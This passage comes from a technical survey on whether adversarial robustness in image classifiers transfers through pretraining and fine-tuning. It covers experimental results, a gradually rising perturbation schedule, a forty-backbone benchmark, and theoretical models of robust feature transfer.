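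Yamada and Otani also fully fine-tuned four of Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50s, which had been adversarially trained with ℓ2 perturbations of sizes from 0.1 to 5. The model trained at 0.1 lost the least performance on corrupted ImageNet images but the most after transfer to detection and segmentation. Downstream, models trained with larger perturbations lost a smaller share of their performance, though they were also less accurate on clean images. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarially trained networks do not transfer robustness, but the result is better described as a reversal of the models' ranking. The test involved no adversarial attack, so it can't show whether adversarial robustness survived.

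Fine-tuning may affect robustness to natural changes differently from adversarial robustness. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues fine-tuned a standard transformer on one style of image, such as photographs or sketches, and tested it on others. Robustness to the change of style rose early in training and then levelled off, whereas adversarial robustness rose and then fell. Full fine-tuning scored 73% on robustness to style changes and linear probing scored 61%, so updating more weights helped in this case.

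### Newer backbones and stronger attacks

Even in 2025 and 2026, few studies use AutoAttack to measure how much robustness remains after a robust backbone is fine-tuned on clean data. The backbones themselves are now much more robust, so more robustness could transfer. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists robust ImageNet models with AutoAttack accuracies from 26% to 64% at 4/255. The ResNet-50 that Shafahi and colleagues used, with about 27% accuracy under PGD-20 at 5/255, would probably rank near the bottom of that list.

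The best recent evidence that robustness survives ordinary fine-tuning comes from *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025). They used very large transformers, adversarially trained on web images and then on ImageNet, as image encoders in LLaVA, with no further adversarial training. Their attack combines versions of Auto-PGD at 4/255. They measured caption quality with CIDEr, which scores agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

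| Image encoder | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, attacked | Reading text, clean | Reading text, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 44.1% | 0% |
| FARE (adversarially fine-tuned CLIP) | 117.3 | 35.1 | 33.4% | 9.7% |
| Adversarially pretrained ViT-G | 110.4 | 76.6 | 24.3% | 14.5% |

With the robust ViT-G, LLaVA keeps 69% of its caption score under attack, compared with 30% with FARE. LLaVA's usual training procedure leaves the image encoder frozen, so this agrees with the older results on frozen backbones, and it was measured under a much better attack. However, on questions that require reading text, LLaVA's clean accuracy is 20 points lower with the robust ViT-G than with standard CLIP. ΔCLIP avoided this loss, so robust pretraining doesn't inevitably cause it.

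Malik and colleagues also connected robust encoders to CLIP's text encoder through a single linear layer trained on ImageNet. The largest encoders stayed robust, but the robust accuracy of a ViT-B and a ResNet-101 fell below 60% on every dataset, even at 1/255. The largest encoders were also trained on far more images, so either size or data could explain the difference.

It may also be possible to get a robust backbone without adversarial training. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) freezes a diffusion model trained only to remove noise from images, then trains a small CIFAR-10 classifier on its internal outputs. One version had 56% accuracy under AutoAttack. An ordinary vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, had 97.9% clean accuracy and 0% under AutoAttack.

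Measured robustness also depends heavily on the attack here. A linear classifier on one set of diffusion features scored 60.6% under PGD-20 but only 4% under AutoAttack. Even AutoAttack can be too weak, because the method adds random noise to each image, which makes the gradients unreliable. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that averaging the gradients over many random draws reduced the accuracy of a similar version from 46.0% to 17.3%. The 56% figure is therefore probably too high as well. So far, frozen diffusion features don't seem to replace adversarial training.

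## Adversarial fine-tuning from standard and from robust pretrained models

Someone who needs a robust downstream model can use adversarial fine-tuning instead of relying on robustness to survive ordinary fine-tuning. Starting from a standard backbone would be convenient because nearly all public pretrained models had standard pretraining. But many of a standard backbone's features are non-robust, so the network has to learn not to rely on them while also learning a new task.

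### The case for robust pretraining

In an early study, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially pretrained a Wide ResNet on ImageNet images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR for five epochs. Training and testing used an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
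| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial pretraining and fine-tuning | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Pretraining left clean accuracy unchanged and raised robust accuracy by 9 to 12 points. Under attack, the CIFAR-10 network trained from scratch classified all its training images correctly but fewer than half of the test images, so it lacked data rather than capacity. Images of unrelated objects help make up for this lack of data. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pretraining data, a smaller network lost only about one point of robust accuracy.

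They also report that pretraining without adversarial examples gave no substantial robustness. But five epochs at a low learning rate give a standard backbone little time to change, so this result doesn't rule out that longer fine-tuning could make one robust.

Three later studies made the comparison with longer fine-tuning. *TWINS* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) concluded that robust pretraining is "indispensable to downstream robustness". *AutoLoRa* (Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli, 2023) and *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) also found that robust backbones did better. The table shows accuracy under PGD-10 at 8/255 after adversarially fine-tuning all the weights.

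| Target (training images) | Backbone | Standard start | Robust start | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | ViT-B | 50.5% | 51.6% | Hua and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000) | Swin-B | 51.8% | 59.1% | Hua and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 (50,000) | ResNet-18 | 27.2% | 32.7% | Xu and colleagues |
| Caltech-256 (about 27,500) | ResNet-50 | 39.9% | 48.4% | Liu and colleagues |
| Caltech-256 (about 14,600) | ViT-B | 25.9% | 36.7% | Hua and colleagues |
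| Stanford Dogs (12,000) | ResNet-50 | 13.3% | 19.8% | Liu and colleagues |
| Birds, CUB-200 (about 6,000) | ResNet-50 | 19.7% | 26.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| DTD textures (under 4,000) | ResNet-18 | 9.6% | 27.3% | Xu and colleagues |

Adversarial fine-tuning worked better from a robust pretrained model than from a standard one in every comparison, but calling robust pretraining "indispensable" is too strong. On the bird dataset, a ResNet-50 reached only 3.7% starting from random weights, 19.7% from standard pretrained weights, and 26.6% from robust pretrained weights. Standard pretraining therefore gave about 70% of the improvement that robust pretraining gave over random weights. This share was 60% on Stanford Dogs and about half on Caltech-256.

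Adversarial fine-tuning from a standard pretrained model tends to do worse, relative to starting from a robust one, as the target dataset gets smaller. With 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two ViT-B models are nearly tied, but on textures the standard model reaches about a third of the robust model's adversarial accuracy. This is only suggestive because the datasets differ in more than size, but it fits the point about data from Hendrycks and colleagues.

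### Fine-tuning settings and small pretraining perturbations

Some of the gap comes from the fine-tuning method. On CIFAR-100, the same standard backbone reached 27.2% with AutoLoRa, the method of Xu and colleagues, but 13.3% with a more common method.

Adversarial fine-tuning usually minimizes the sum of an ordinary loss on clean images and a penalty for predictions that change under attack. Xu and colleagues found that the gradients of these two terms often point in nearly unrelated or opposite directions. Their method, AutoLoRa, therefore trains a small extra set of weights on the clean images and discards it after training. The backbone learns from the attacked images and from the predictions made with the extra weights.

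AutoLoRa also sets the learning rate automatically, whereas the usual method used settings that Liu and colleagues had chosen for robust backbones. Those settings may have been wrong for standard backbones. With robust backbones, AutoLoRa's advantage was mostly 1 to 4 points. But poor settings can't fully explain the weak results with standard backbones, because no method got one above 10% on textures.

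Xu and colleagues also varied the perturbation size in pretraining while keeping it at 8/255 for fine-tuning and testing. This experiment bears more directly on non-robust features.

| ε in pretraining | 0 (standard) | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 27.2% | 30.0% | 31.6% | 32.7% | 33.3% |
| Robust accuracy, DTD textures | 9.6% | 24.4% | 26.4% | 27.3% | 27.6% |

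On textures, pretraining at ε = 1/255 gives more than 80% of the benefit. A backbone trained at that ε presumably still has many features that an attack of 8/255 can reverse. So it seems that a backbone can be a good start for robust fine-tuning even if it keeps some features that are non-robust at the final ε. Removing the most fragile ones may be enough, although adversarial pretraining could also help in other ways, such as by making the loss smoother and easier to optimize.

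### Updating only part of a standard backbone

Hua and colleagues tested six ways of fine-tuning and found that the choice of pretrained backbone mattered most when few weights could change. With adversarial linear probing on CIFAR-10, a standard ViT-B reached 53.0% clean accuracy and 0.2% robust accuracy, while a robustly pretrained one reached 84.4% and 35.8%. With adversarial LoRA on Caltech-256, the standard ViT-B reached about 1% clean accuracy and the robust one 75.2%.

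The 0.2% robust accuracy does not show that a frozen standard backbone has no robust features at 8/255. A classifier that labeled every CIFAR-10 image a cat would keep 10% accuracy under any attack, so either the training or the choice of which epoch to keep was clearly not maximizing robustness. LoRA's 1% clean accuracy on Caltech-256 also looks like failed training rather than a limit set by the features.

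Full fine-tuning of the same standard ViT-B gave 50.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The pretrained weights were therefore a workable starting point, even though the linear probe on the backbone's outputs had almost no robust accuracy.

Hua and colleagues propose robust linear initialization, a method for fine-tuning robust backbones. It trains the new classifier by adversarial linear probing, then adversarially fine-tunes the whole network, so that a random classifier doesn't disrupt the backbone early on. With full fine-tuning of Swin-B, the method raised average robust accuracy over five datasets from 40.0% to 46.3%.

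Most of that gain comes from Stanford Dogs, where robust accuracy rose from 24.8% to 45.6%. The photographs in Stanford Dogs come from ImageNet, so the robust backbone had already learned these breeds through adversarial training, quite possibly from some of the test images. Linear probing alone gave 45.5% on this dataset. On the other four datasets, the average gain was 2.6 points.

The method also needs two rounds of adversarial training. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that the single-step FGSM attack works about as well as PGD in the first round but gives slightly less robustness in the second.

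### A benchmark of forty backbones

The three studies above used only a few backbones each. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* compares 40, five of them robust, on six datasets with between 1,020 and 6,922 training images each: Caltech-101, Aircraft, Flowers, Pets, Cars and a set of satellite photographs. It uses three protocols: full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, full fine-tuning for 5, and linear probing for 50. All three train on ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255.

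Each backbone also gets two losses. One is standard adversarial training, and the other is TRADES:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image $x$. The second measures how much the predicted class probabilities $f_\theta$ change between $x$ and the attacked image $x'$. The benchmark sets β to 1.

The 30 tests cover six datasets, each with clean images, artificial corruptions, and AutoAttack in three norms (ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1). Each test ranks the 80 pairs of backbone and loss, and a pair's score is the number of pairs it beats, summed over all 30 tests.

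Robust backbones take the top three places both after 5 epochs and with linear probing. After 50 epochs, the top backbone is ConvNeXt-B, a large convolutional network with standard pretraining on ImageNet-22k (the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images). The best robust backbone ranks ninth.

Robust backbones win under the two restricted protocols, but their absolute accuracy is low. Over the 30 tests, the first-placed pair averages 20% accuracy after 5 epochs and 30% with linear probing, compared with 66% after 50 epochs. When pairs are ordered by average accuracy instead of ranks, a standard Swin-B comes second after 5 epochs, and standard backbones come second to fourth with linear probing.

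Five epochs also allow very few weight updates. The benchmark updates the weights once per batch of 1,042 images, so it makes about 5 updates in total on Flowers and 35 on Cars. This protocol therefore mainly measures how ready a backbone is at the start, which gives a robust one an advantage.

At 50 epochs, the problem is instead that the winning backbone was pretrained on about ten times as many images as the five robust backbones, which used only the 1.3 million images in ImageNet-1k. A fairer comparison uses backbones that share an architecture and were both pretrained on ImageNet-1k. The table gives average accuracy over the 30 tests after 50 epochs, with the better of the two losses for each backbone.

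| Architecture | Standard pretraining | Robust pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T (smaller) | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ViT-B | 41.7% | 30.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 39.3% |
| DeiT-S (a small transformer) | 28.0% | 44.0% |

Robust pretraining does better in three of the five comparisons, one of them by less than a point, and worse in the other two. So with enough epochs, neither kind of pretraining is clearly better on this mixture of tests. The large differences in both directions may partly reflect tuning. The search over learning rates and other settings was limited to 140 minutes per configuration, so slow models got fewer attempts.

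More source data doesn't reliably help either. ConvNeXt-B gains 11 points from pretraining on ImageNet-22k instead of ImageNet-1k, but ViT-B loses 11 and ConvNeXt-T loses 2.

### When a fixed perturbation size prevents learning

Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, investigated why standard backbones sometimes fail so badly. They adversarially fine-tuned six of them on five datasets for 50 epochs. With a fixed ε of 4/255, Swin-B hardly learned the Aircraft task, ending with 7.7% clean accuracy and 4.8% under attack.

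The loss of accuracy varied with the dataset and backbone. On Caltech-256, the same Swin-B reached 80.0% clean and 57.2% robust accuracy. But even at ε = 1/255, some models lost up to 14 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

The failures begin early in training. In ordinary fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch. In adversarial fine-tuning with a fixed ε of 4/255, it first passes 5% at around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, around epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Models that start learning later finish with lower accuracy (correlation above 0.9).

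Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the delay causes the poor result by leaving the models too little time to learn. That is plausible, but a larger ε could independently cause both the delay and the poor result. Training for 100 or 200 epochs at a fixed ε would show whether the models eventually catch up.

The example with 401 features shows why a fixed ε might delay learning. Suppose that a pretrained network initially has only the 400 weak features. Attacks with ε = 0.2 make the average of these features wrong nearly every time, so adversarial training at that ε pushes the classifier to ignore them, and the network can do little better than guess until it learns a robust feature. With ε = 0.05, the average is still right 84% of the time under attack, so the network can learn the task from it.

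### Raising ε gradually

The solution that Ngnawé and colleagues propose is to start with ordinary fine-tuning and then raise the perturbation size. If $\varepsilon_g$ is the final size, the size at epoch $t$ is

$$\varepsilon(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t < T_1 \\ \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1}\,\varepsilon_g & T_1 \le t < T_2 \\ \varepsilon_g & t \ge T_2 \end{cases}$$

With $T_1$ set to 12 and $T_2$ to 37, about the first quarter of training uses clean images and the last quarter uses the full ε. At epoch 22, for example, a run with a full ε of 4/255 trains on perturbations of size 1.6/255.

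The table shows results on Aircraft at 4/255, with clean accuracy followed by accuracy under Auto-PGD. The last column shows results for robust backbones of the same architecture, fine-tuned at a fixed ε.

| Backbone | Standard, fixed ε | Standard, rising ε | Robust, fixed ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B | 7.7% / 4.8% | 73.8% / 32.0% | 74.0% / 56.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 7.6% / 4.5% | 78.4% / 38.0% | 78.3% / 62.0% |
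| ViT-B | 6.4% / 2.8% | 58.6% / 13.2% | 63.0% / 43.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 8.4% / 2.9% | 53.1% / 11.1% | 63.1% / 41.8% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | 3.1% / 2.5% | 81.7% / 50.7% | – |

Ngnawé and colleagues chose the schedule based on results for Swin-B on Aircraft, so that result alone would be weak evidence. But clean accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of backbone and dataset, at both 4/255 and 8/255. The attack used in the evaluation also doesn't greatly overstate robustness, since AutoAttack lowers the 32.0% only to 31.4%.

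Robust accuracy improved less consistently. At 4/255, the fixed ε gave higher robust accuracy in 9 of the 30 combinations, mostly those where it hadn't failed. On Stanford Dogs, all four backbones without image-text pretraining were more robust with a fixed ε.

The increase has to be gradual, as these results for Swin-B on Cars at 4/255 show:

| $T_1$ | $T_2$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
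| 0 | 0 (fixed ε) | 60.2% | 31.9% |
| 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% |
| 12 | 12 (sudden switch) | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 37 (main schedule) | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| 25 | 50 | 84.3% | 24.8% |

After a sudden switch at epoch 12, a model that had already learned the task collapses and doesn't recover. Reaching full strength at epoch 25 gives 5 points more robustness than the main schedule. Spending half of training on clean images greatly reduces robustness, probably because the model never has time to adapt to the full ε. Drawing ε at random for each epoch also works poorly. On Aircraft, it gave Swin-B only 30.1% clean accuracy, presumably because large perturbations can come early.

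### Expected robustness

To compare models that trade clean accuracy for robustness, Ngnawé and colleagues average accuracy over all perturbation sizes up to the target:

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_g}\int_0^{\varepsilon_g} \mathrm{Acc}_\varepsilon(f)\,d\varepsilon$$

They call this expected robustness, and estimate it by attacking the model $f$ at perturbation sizes in steps of 1/255. For Swin-B on Aircraft at 4/255, expected robustness is 6.1% with a fixed ε and 53.8% with a rising ε.

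The metric reflects what happens between the two endpoints, but it can rise even when accuracy at the full ε falls. On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, the schedule lowered Swin-B's robust accuracy from 11.1% to 8.7% but raised its expected robustness from 26.7% to 31.1%. The metric averages over perturbation sizes as if all were equally likely, but an attacker who can use the full ε has no reason to use less, so accuracy at the full ε matters more for security.

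### Two results that seem to conflict

The benchmark of 40 backbones also used a fixed ε of 4/255 on small datasets, including Aircraft, yet standard backbones performed best. The loss may partly explain this, since all of the benchmark's top ten pairs use TRADES, whose first term rewards correct answers on clean images throughout training. A network can learn the task from that term even when it learns little from the attacked images. The first 12 epochs of the schedule have roughly the same effect. Ngnawé and colleagues used standard adversarial training, which has no such term.

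The benchmark's results are consistent with this. For a CLIP ViT-B, TRADES raised average accuracy after 50 epochs from 28.5% to 42.8%. But it also helped some robust backbones, including ConvNeXt-B, so compensating for non-robust pretraining can't be its only benefit. The longer search for good settings, 140 minutes instead of 30, may also have contributed.

### What a standard start still lacks

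On Aircraft, the schedule brings the standard Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B level with their robust counterparts in clean accuracy but leaves them 24 points behind under attack. The standard Swin-B loses 57% of its clean accuracy under attack, while the robust one loses 24%. The adapted standard model evidently still relies on many non-robust features, although its last 13 epochs of training used attacks of the same size. For ConvNeXt-B, pretraining data can't explain the gap, because the standard model was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k and the robust one only on ImageNet-1k.

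The gap is smaller on easier tasks. On Caltech-256, the standard pretrained ConvNeXt-B fine-tuned with a rising ε has 89.4% clean and 61.5% robust accuracy, compared with 85.2% and 67.1% for the robust pretrained one fine-tuned at a fixed ε.

On Cars, a standard backbone outperforms the robust one. CLIP ConvNeXt-B reaches 90.9% clean and 74.1% robust accuracy with the schedule, while the robust ConvNeXt-B reaches 86.1% and 68.4% with a fixed ε. The CLIP model's training set, LAION-2B, probably includes many captioned pictures of cars. Hua and colleagues concluded that a large standard model like CLIP can't substitute for robust pretraining, after a CLIP ViT-B reached only 5.3% robust accuracy on Caltech-256. That conclusion now seems to hold only for a fixed ε, and perhaps only for transformers.

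A standard backbone is therefore a valuable start for robust training, but its non-robust features may not be the reason. Adversarial fine-tuning may mainly build on the backbone's robust features, such as detectors for strong edges and large shapes. Resetting different layers to random weights before fine-tuning would show which layers help. If most of the benefit came from the early layers, general visual features would be the likelier explanation, and the non-robust features near the output would mostly be something the network has to unlearn.

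Unlearning non-robust features takes data and compute. In a 50-epoch run with a seven-step attack, the ε schedule saves only about a fifth of the compute used by fixed-ε training, by skipping the attack in the first 12 epochs. For a small dataset of fine-grained classes, a public robust backbone is usually the better choice if one exists. With more target images or a much larger source dataset, a standard backbone can come close to a robust one or do better.

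## Mathematical models of robust and non-robust transfer

Nobody can list all the features that a trained image network uses, so experiments on images usually leave several explanations open. In a mathematical model, the researcher chooses the features and can calculate what each one contributes to a new task. The results apply to real networks only to the extent that images resemble the model.

### The 401 features on a new task

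The example with one reliable feature and 400 weak ones extends to transfer, though this version is an illustration, not a published result. Suppose the target task has 25 labelled examples and the same features as the source task.

A classifier trained from scratch could weight each feature by the average of label times feature over the 25 examples. For a weak feature, this average has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1/√25 = 0.2, so it is mostly noise. The 400 weights add up to about 40, and their squares to about 400 × (0.1² + 0.2²) = 20. On a new example, the label times the weighted sum has mean 0.1 × 40 = 4 and standard deviation √20 ≈ 4.47. Accuracy is therefore

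$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{\sqrt{20}}\right) = \Phi(0.89) \approx 81\%$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This leaves out the reliable feature, which would raise accuracy to about 85%.

With plentiful source data, standard pretraining learns to weight the 400 weak features equally, so we can model the standard backbone as outputting their average. Linear probing then only has to learn the sign of one weight, and 25 examples are ample for that. The resulting accuracy is Φ(0.1/0.05) = Φ(2) = 97.7%. A robust backbone outputs only the reliable feature, which gives 90% accuracy.

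An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.2 does the most damage by moving each feature against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by 0.2 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For the classifier trained from scratch, that sum is about 72, so the mean score drops from 4 to about −10.3 and accuracy falls to Φ(−10.3/4.47) ≈ 1%. The last column of the table gives the results when the 400 features carry no signal in the new task.

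| Classifier | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ attack, ε = 0.2 | Clean accuracy, weak features carry no signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained from scratch, 25 examples | 81% | 1% | 50% |
| Standard backbone | 97.7% | 2.3% | 50% |
| Robust backbone | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the weak features keep a fraction q of their original mean, the standard backbone's clean accuracy is Φ(2q). This is below the robust backbone's 90% when q is less than 0.64, so robust pretraining gives better clean accuracy only if the weak features lose more than about a third of their mean. The classifier trained from scratch needs about 70 examples to reach 90% accuracy and about 770 to reach 97%.

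The example matches the results on Pets, where standard pretraining greatly raised clean accuracy and left the model fragile. With q near 1, it also matches the accuracy losses that Salman and colleagues found on detailed photographs after robust pretraining with a large ε. A q near 0 corresponds to Utrera and colleagues' hypothesis that non-robust features help mainly within one dataset while robust ones carry over to others. The large gains they found on digits and characters are consistent with that hypothesis.

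Other findings don't fit the example. In it, training from scratch gives no more robustness than standard pretraining, but on Alphabet the network trained from scratch was far more robust than the fine-tuned one. The example's robust backbone also stays exactly as robust on the new task, whereas the frozen ImageNet backbone of Shafahi and colleagues became clearly more fragile on CIFAR-10. Real features range continuously from fragile to robust, so a model with only two kinds can't explain why the best ε differs between datasets.

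### How adversarial training could find better features

Robust pretraining might also help when the source and target tasks depend on the same features. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, prove that robust pretraining recovers those features more accurately under certain conditions.

Their model has T source tasks with two classes each. An example from task t is a list of p numbers,

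$$x = y\,\mu_t + \eta, \qquad \mu_t = B a_t$$

where η is noise and B is a matrix with r columns, far fewer than p. All the tasks, including the target, therefore depend on the same r directions, and each task combines them in its own way through $a_t$. Pretraining first fits a weight vector β of length at most 1 to each source task, by making the average of $y\,(\beta\cdot x)$ as large as possible. A singular value decomposition then finds the r directions that best fit all T vectors. These directions form the backbone, and linear probing fits r weights to the target data.

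The effect of adversarial training is easy to derive. Let $m_t$ be the average of $yx$ over the task's n examples, which is $\mu_t$ plus some remaining noise. An ℓ2 attack of size ε can lower the score by at most $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_2$, so adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\|\beta\|_2\le 1}\; -\beta\cdot m_t + \varepsilon\,\|\beta\|_2$$

If $m_t$ is longer than ε, the solution is the unit vector in the direction of $m_t$, as in standard training. If $m_t$ is shorter, the solution is β = 0, and the task has no effect on pretraining.

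Suppose the noise in $m_t$ has length 0.5, and the signal has length 1 in half the tasks and 10 in the others. The estimated direction is then about 27° off for a weak task and 3° off for a strong one. Standard training gives both kinds of task equal weight, while adversarial training with ε = 5 uses only the strong ones.

The main theorem makes this general. It assumes that a fixed share of the tasks have signals at least of order $\alpha_T$, which grows with the number of tasks, while the other signals stay near 1. The strong tasks must cover all r directions, and ε must lie between the two groups. With high probability, the error in the recovered directions is then at most of order

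$$\frac{1}{\alpha_T}\left(\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{p\,r^2}{nT}}+\sqrt{\frac{r^2\log n}{nT}}\right)$$

The bound for standard training is the same but without the factor $1/\alpha_T$. Adversarial training can improve the target classifier even though the adversarially trained model does badly on the weak source tasks. This fits the finding that robust ImageNet models sometimes transfer better despite lower ImageNet accuracy.

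A second theorem covers ℓ∞ attacks, for which the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty gives zero weight to any input whose average in $m_t$ is below ε. If only about s of the p inputs carry signal in each task, the bound contains s² instead of p, apart from a logarithmic factor. The theorem gives only a lower limit for ε, but there must also be an upper limit, because a large enough ε would set every weight to zero.

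For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, p is 150,528, so s would have to be well below 388. Objects in photographs usually cover far more pixels than that. Deng and colleagues argue that images become sparse after a suitable transformation, but an ℓ∞ limit on the transformed values isn't the same as one on the pixels.

Adversarial training brings no gain in this model without unequal signals or sparsity, because standard training is already close to the best possible. The theorems also compare upper bounds on the two errors, which alone doesn't prove that standard training does worse. The ℓ2 gain depends on standard training giving every task a vector of the same length. Applying the decomposition to the averages $m_t$ themselves would favour the strong tasks even without adversarial examples.

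The requirement that strong tasks cover all r directions matters most for real images. If some directions appeared only in weak tasks, adversarial training would discard them, and performance would drop on target tasks that needed them. Fine plumage details could be among these directions, since they mainly help with ImageNet classes that are hard to tell apart. That would explain why robust pretraining with a large ε does badly on bird species.

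In their experiments, Deng and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier for CIFAR on the frozen backbone. Some models used only 10% of the ImageNet labels, and others added pseudo-labels, which are a first model's predictions on the remaining images. Robust pretraining used adversarial perturbations with an ℓ2 size of 1.

| Source data | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, robust |
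| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of ImageNet | 73.0% | 82.8% | 51.0% | 62.6% |
| The same, plus pseudo-labels for the other 90% | 78.8% | 87.8% | 58.4% | 69.5% |

Robust pretraining adds 9 to 12 points, and pseudo-labels add about 5 to 7. But the experiments follow the method of Salman and colleagues, whose standard baselines on CIFAR were low. The experiments also don't test the proposed mechanism. Pretraining a standard model only on the ImageNet classes that are easiest to distinguish would test this mechanism directly. If the theory is right, much of the gain should appear without adversarial training.

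### What a stable backbone guarantees

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, assume nothing about the data or the pretraining. They consider any backbone g followed by a linear classifier, which gives class i the score $W_i\cdot g(x)$. Suppose the classifier predicts class y for an image. Its lead over another class j is $(W_y-W_j)\cdot g(x)$, and a perturbation δ changes this lead by

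$$(W_y-W_j)\cdot\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this change is at most the length of $W_y-W_j$ times the distance that the backbone's output moves. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as

$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \;<\; \min_{j\ne y}\frac{(W_y-W_j)\cdot g(x)}{\|W_y-W_j\|_2}$$

A similar argument bounds the loss, because cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest change in any class score. The average increase in loss under attack is therefore at most $2\max_i\|W_i\|_2$ times the *adversarial sensitivity score*, which is the furthest an attack can move the backbone's output, averaged over images.

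The sensitivity of the backbone limits how much robustness a linear classifier can lose. But a classifier on a fragile backbone can still be robust if it gives the fragile outputs no weight.

Nern and colleagues tested the bound by linear probing two robustly pretrained Wide ResNets. They attacked both models with PGD-20, using an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 model and 1/255 for the ImageNet model. Intel Image is a set of landscape and street photographs in six classes. The third column of the table is derived from their published scores and weights.

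| Source and target | Sensitivity score | Largest loss increase under the bound | Measured loss increase | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 8.6 | 0.74 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 1.05 | 6.5 | 0.47 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 19.4 | 0.80 | 84% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 2.75 | 7.7 | 0.14 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
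| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 59.7 | 4.14 | 92% | 16% |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 213 | 9.4 | 87% | 0% |

The bound always holds but is 12 to 55 times too large. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so a guarantee that the loss rises by at most 8.6 is not useful in practice. The condition for single images is also too strict. With the CIFAR-100 backbone, 13.4% of CIFAR-10 images meet it, although 42.2% withstand the attack. All the images that meet the condition withstand the attack, but this isn't fully guaranteed, because PGD may miss the perturbation that moves the output furthest.

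The score is more useful as a warning. For the ImageNet backbone, a higher score goes with lower robust accuracy across all three targets. The pattern is less clear for the CIFAR-100 backbone, where the target with the lowest score loses the largest share of its accuracy. Like steepness, the score depends on the scale of the outputs, so comparing it between backbones means little.

The loss bound also suggests keeping the classifier's weights small. When Nern and colleagues penalized large weights, the increase in loss under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.74 to 0.46 with the CIFAR-100 backbone. This doesn't show that the classifier became more robust, because halving every weight also shrinks the increase in loss without changing any predictions.

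After full fine-tuning, the original backbone's score no longer predicts robustness, because the theorem now applies to the changed backbone. For the CIFAR-100 model moved to CIFAR-10, fine-tuning on clean images raised the score from 0.98 to 8.93 and lowered robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%. For the ImageNet model moved to Fashion-MNIST, it lowered the score from 53.2 to 9.0 and raised robust accuracy from 0% to 63.5%. So fine-tuning on clean images can increase robustness when the frozen backbone is very sensitive to the target images, at least against perturbations as small as 1/255.

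Another of their experiments shows that sensitivity need not come from learned features. On drawings of simple shapes, a network with random weights scored 29.3 under an ℓ∞ attack, compared with 23.8 after standard training and 2.3 after adversarial training.

This theory is the closest to real image networks because it holds for any backbone. It is this general because it does not explain why a backbone that is stable on source images should also be stable on target images, which is the hardest question.

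### Whether the backbone needs adversarial training

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) studies a model in which every image combines a few patterns from a fixed dictionary shared by source and target images. Adversarial pretraining favours neurons that each respond to a single pattern, and a classifier trained on their outputs with clean target data is robust. Standard pretraining can reach its lowest possible loss with neurons that mix many patterns, which make the downstream classifier fragile. The proof shows only that such a solution exists, so standard pretraining might still find a more robust one.

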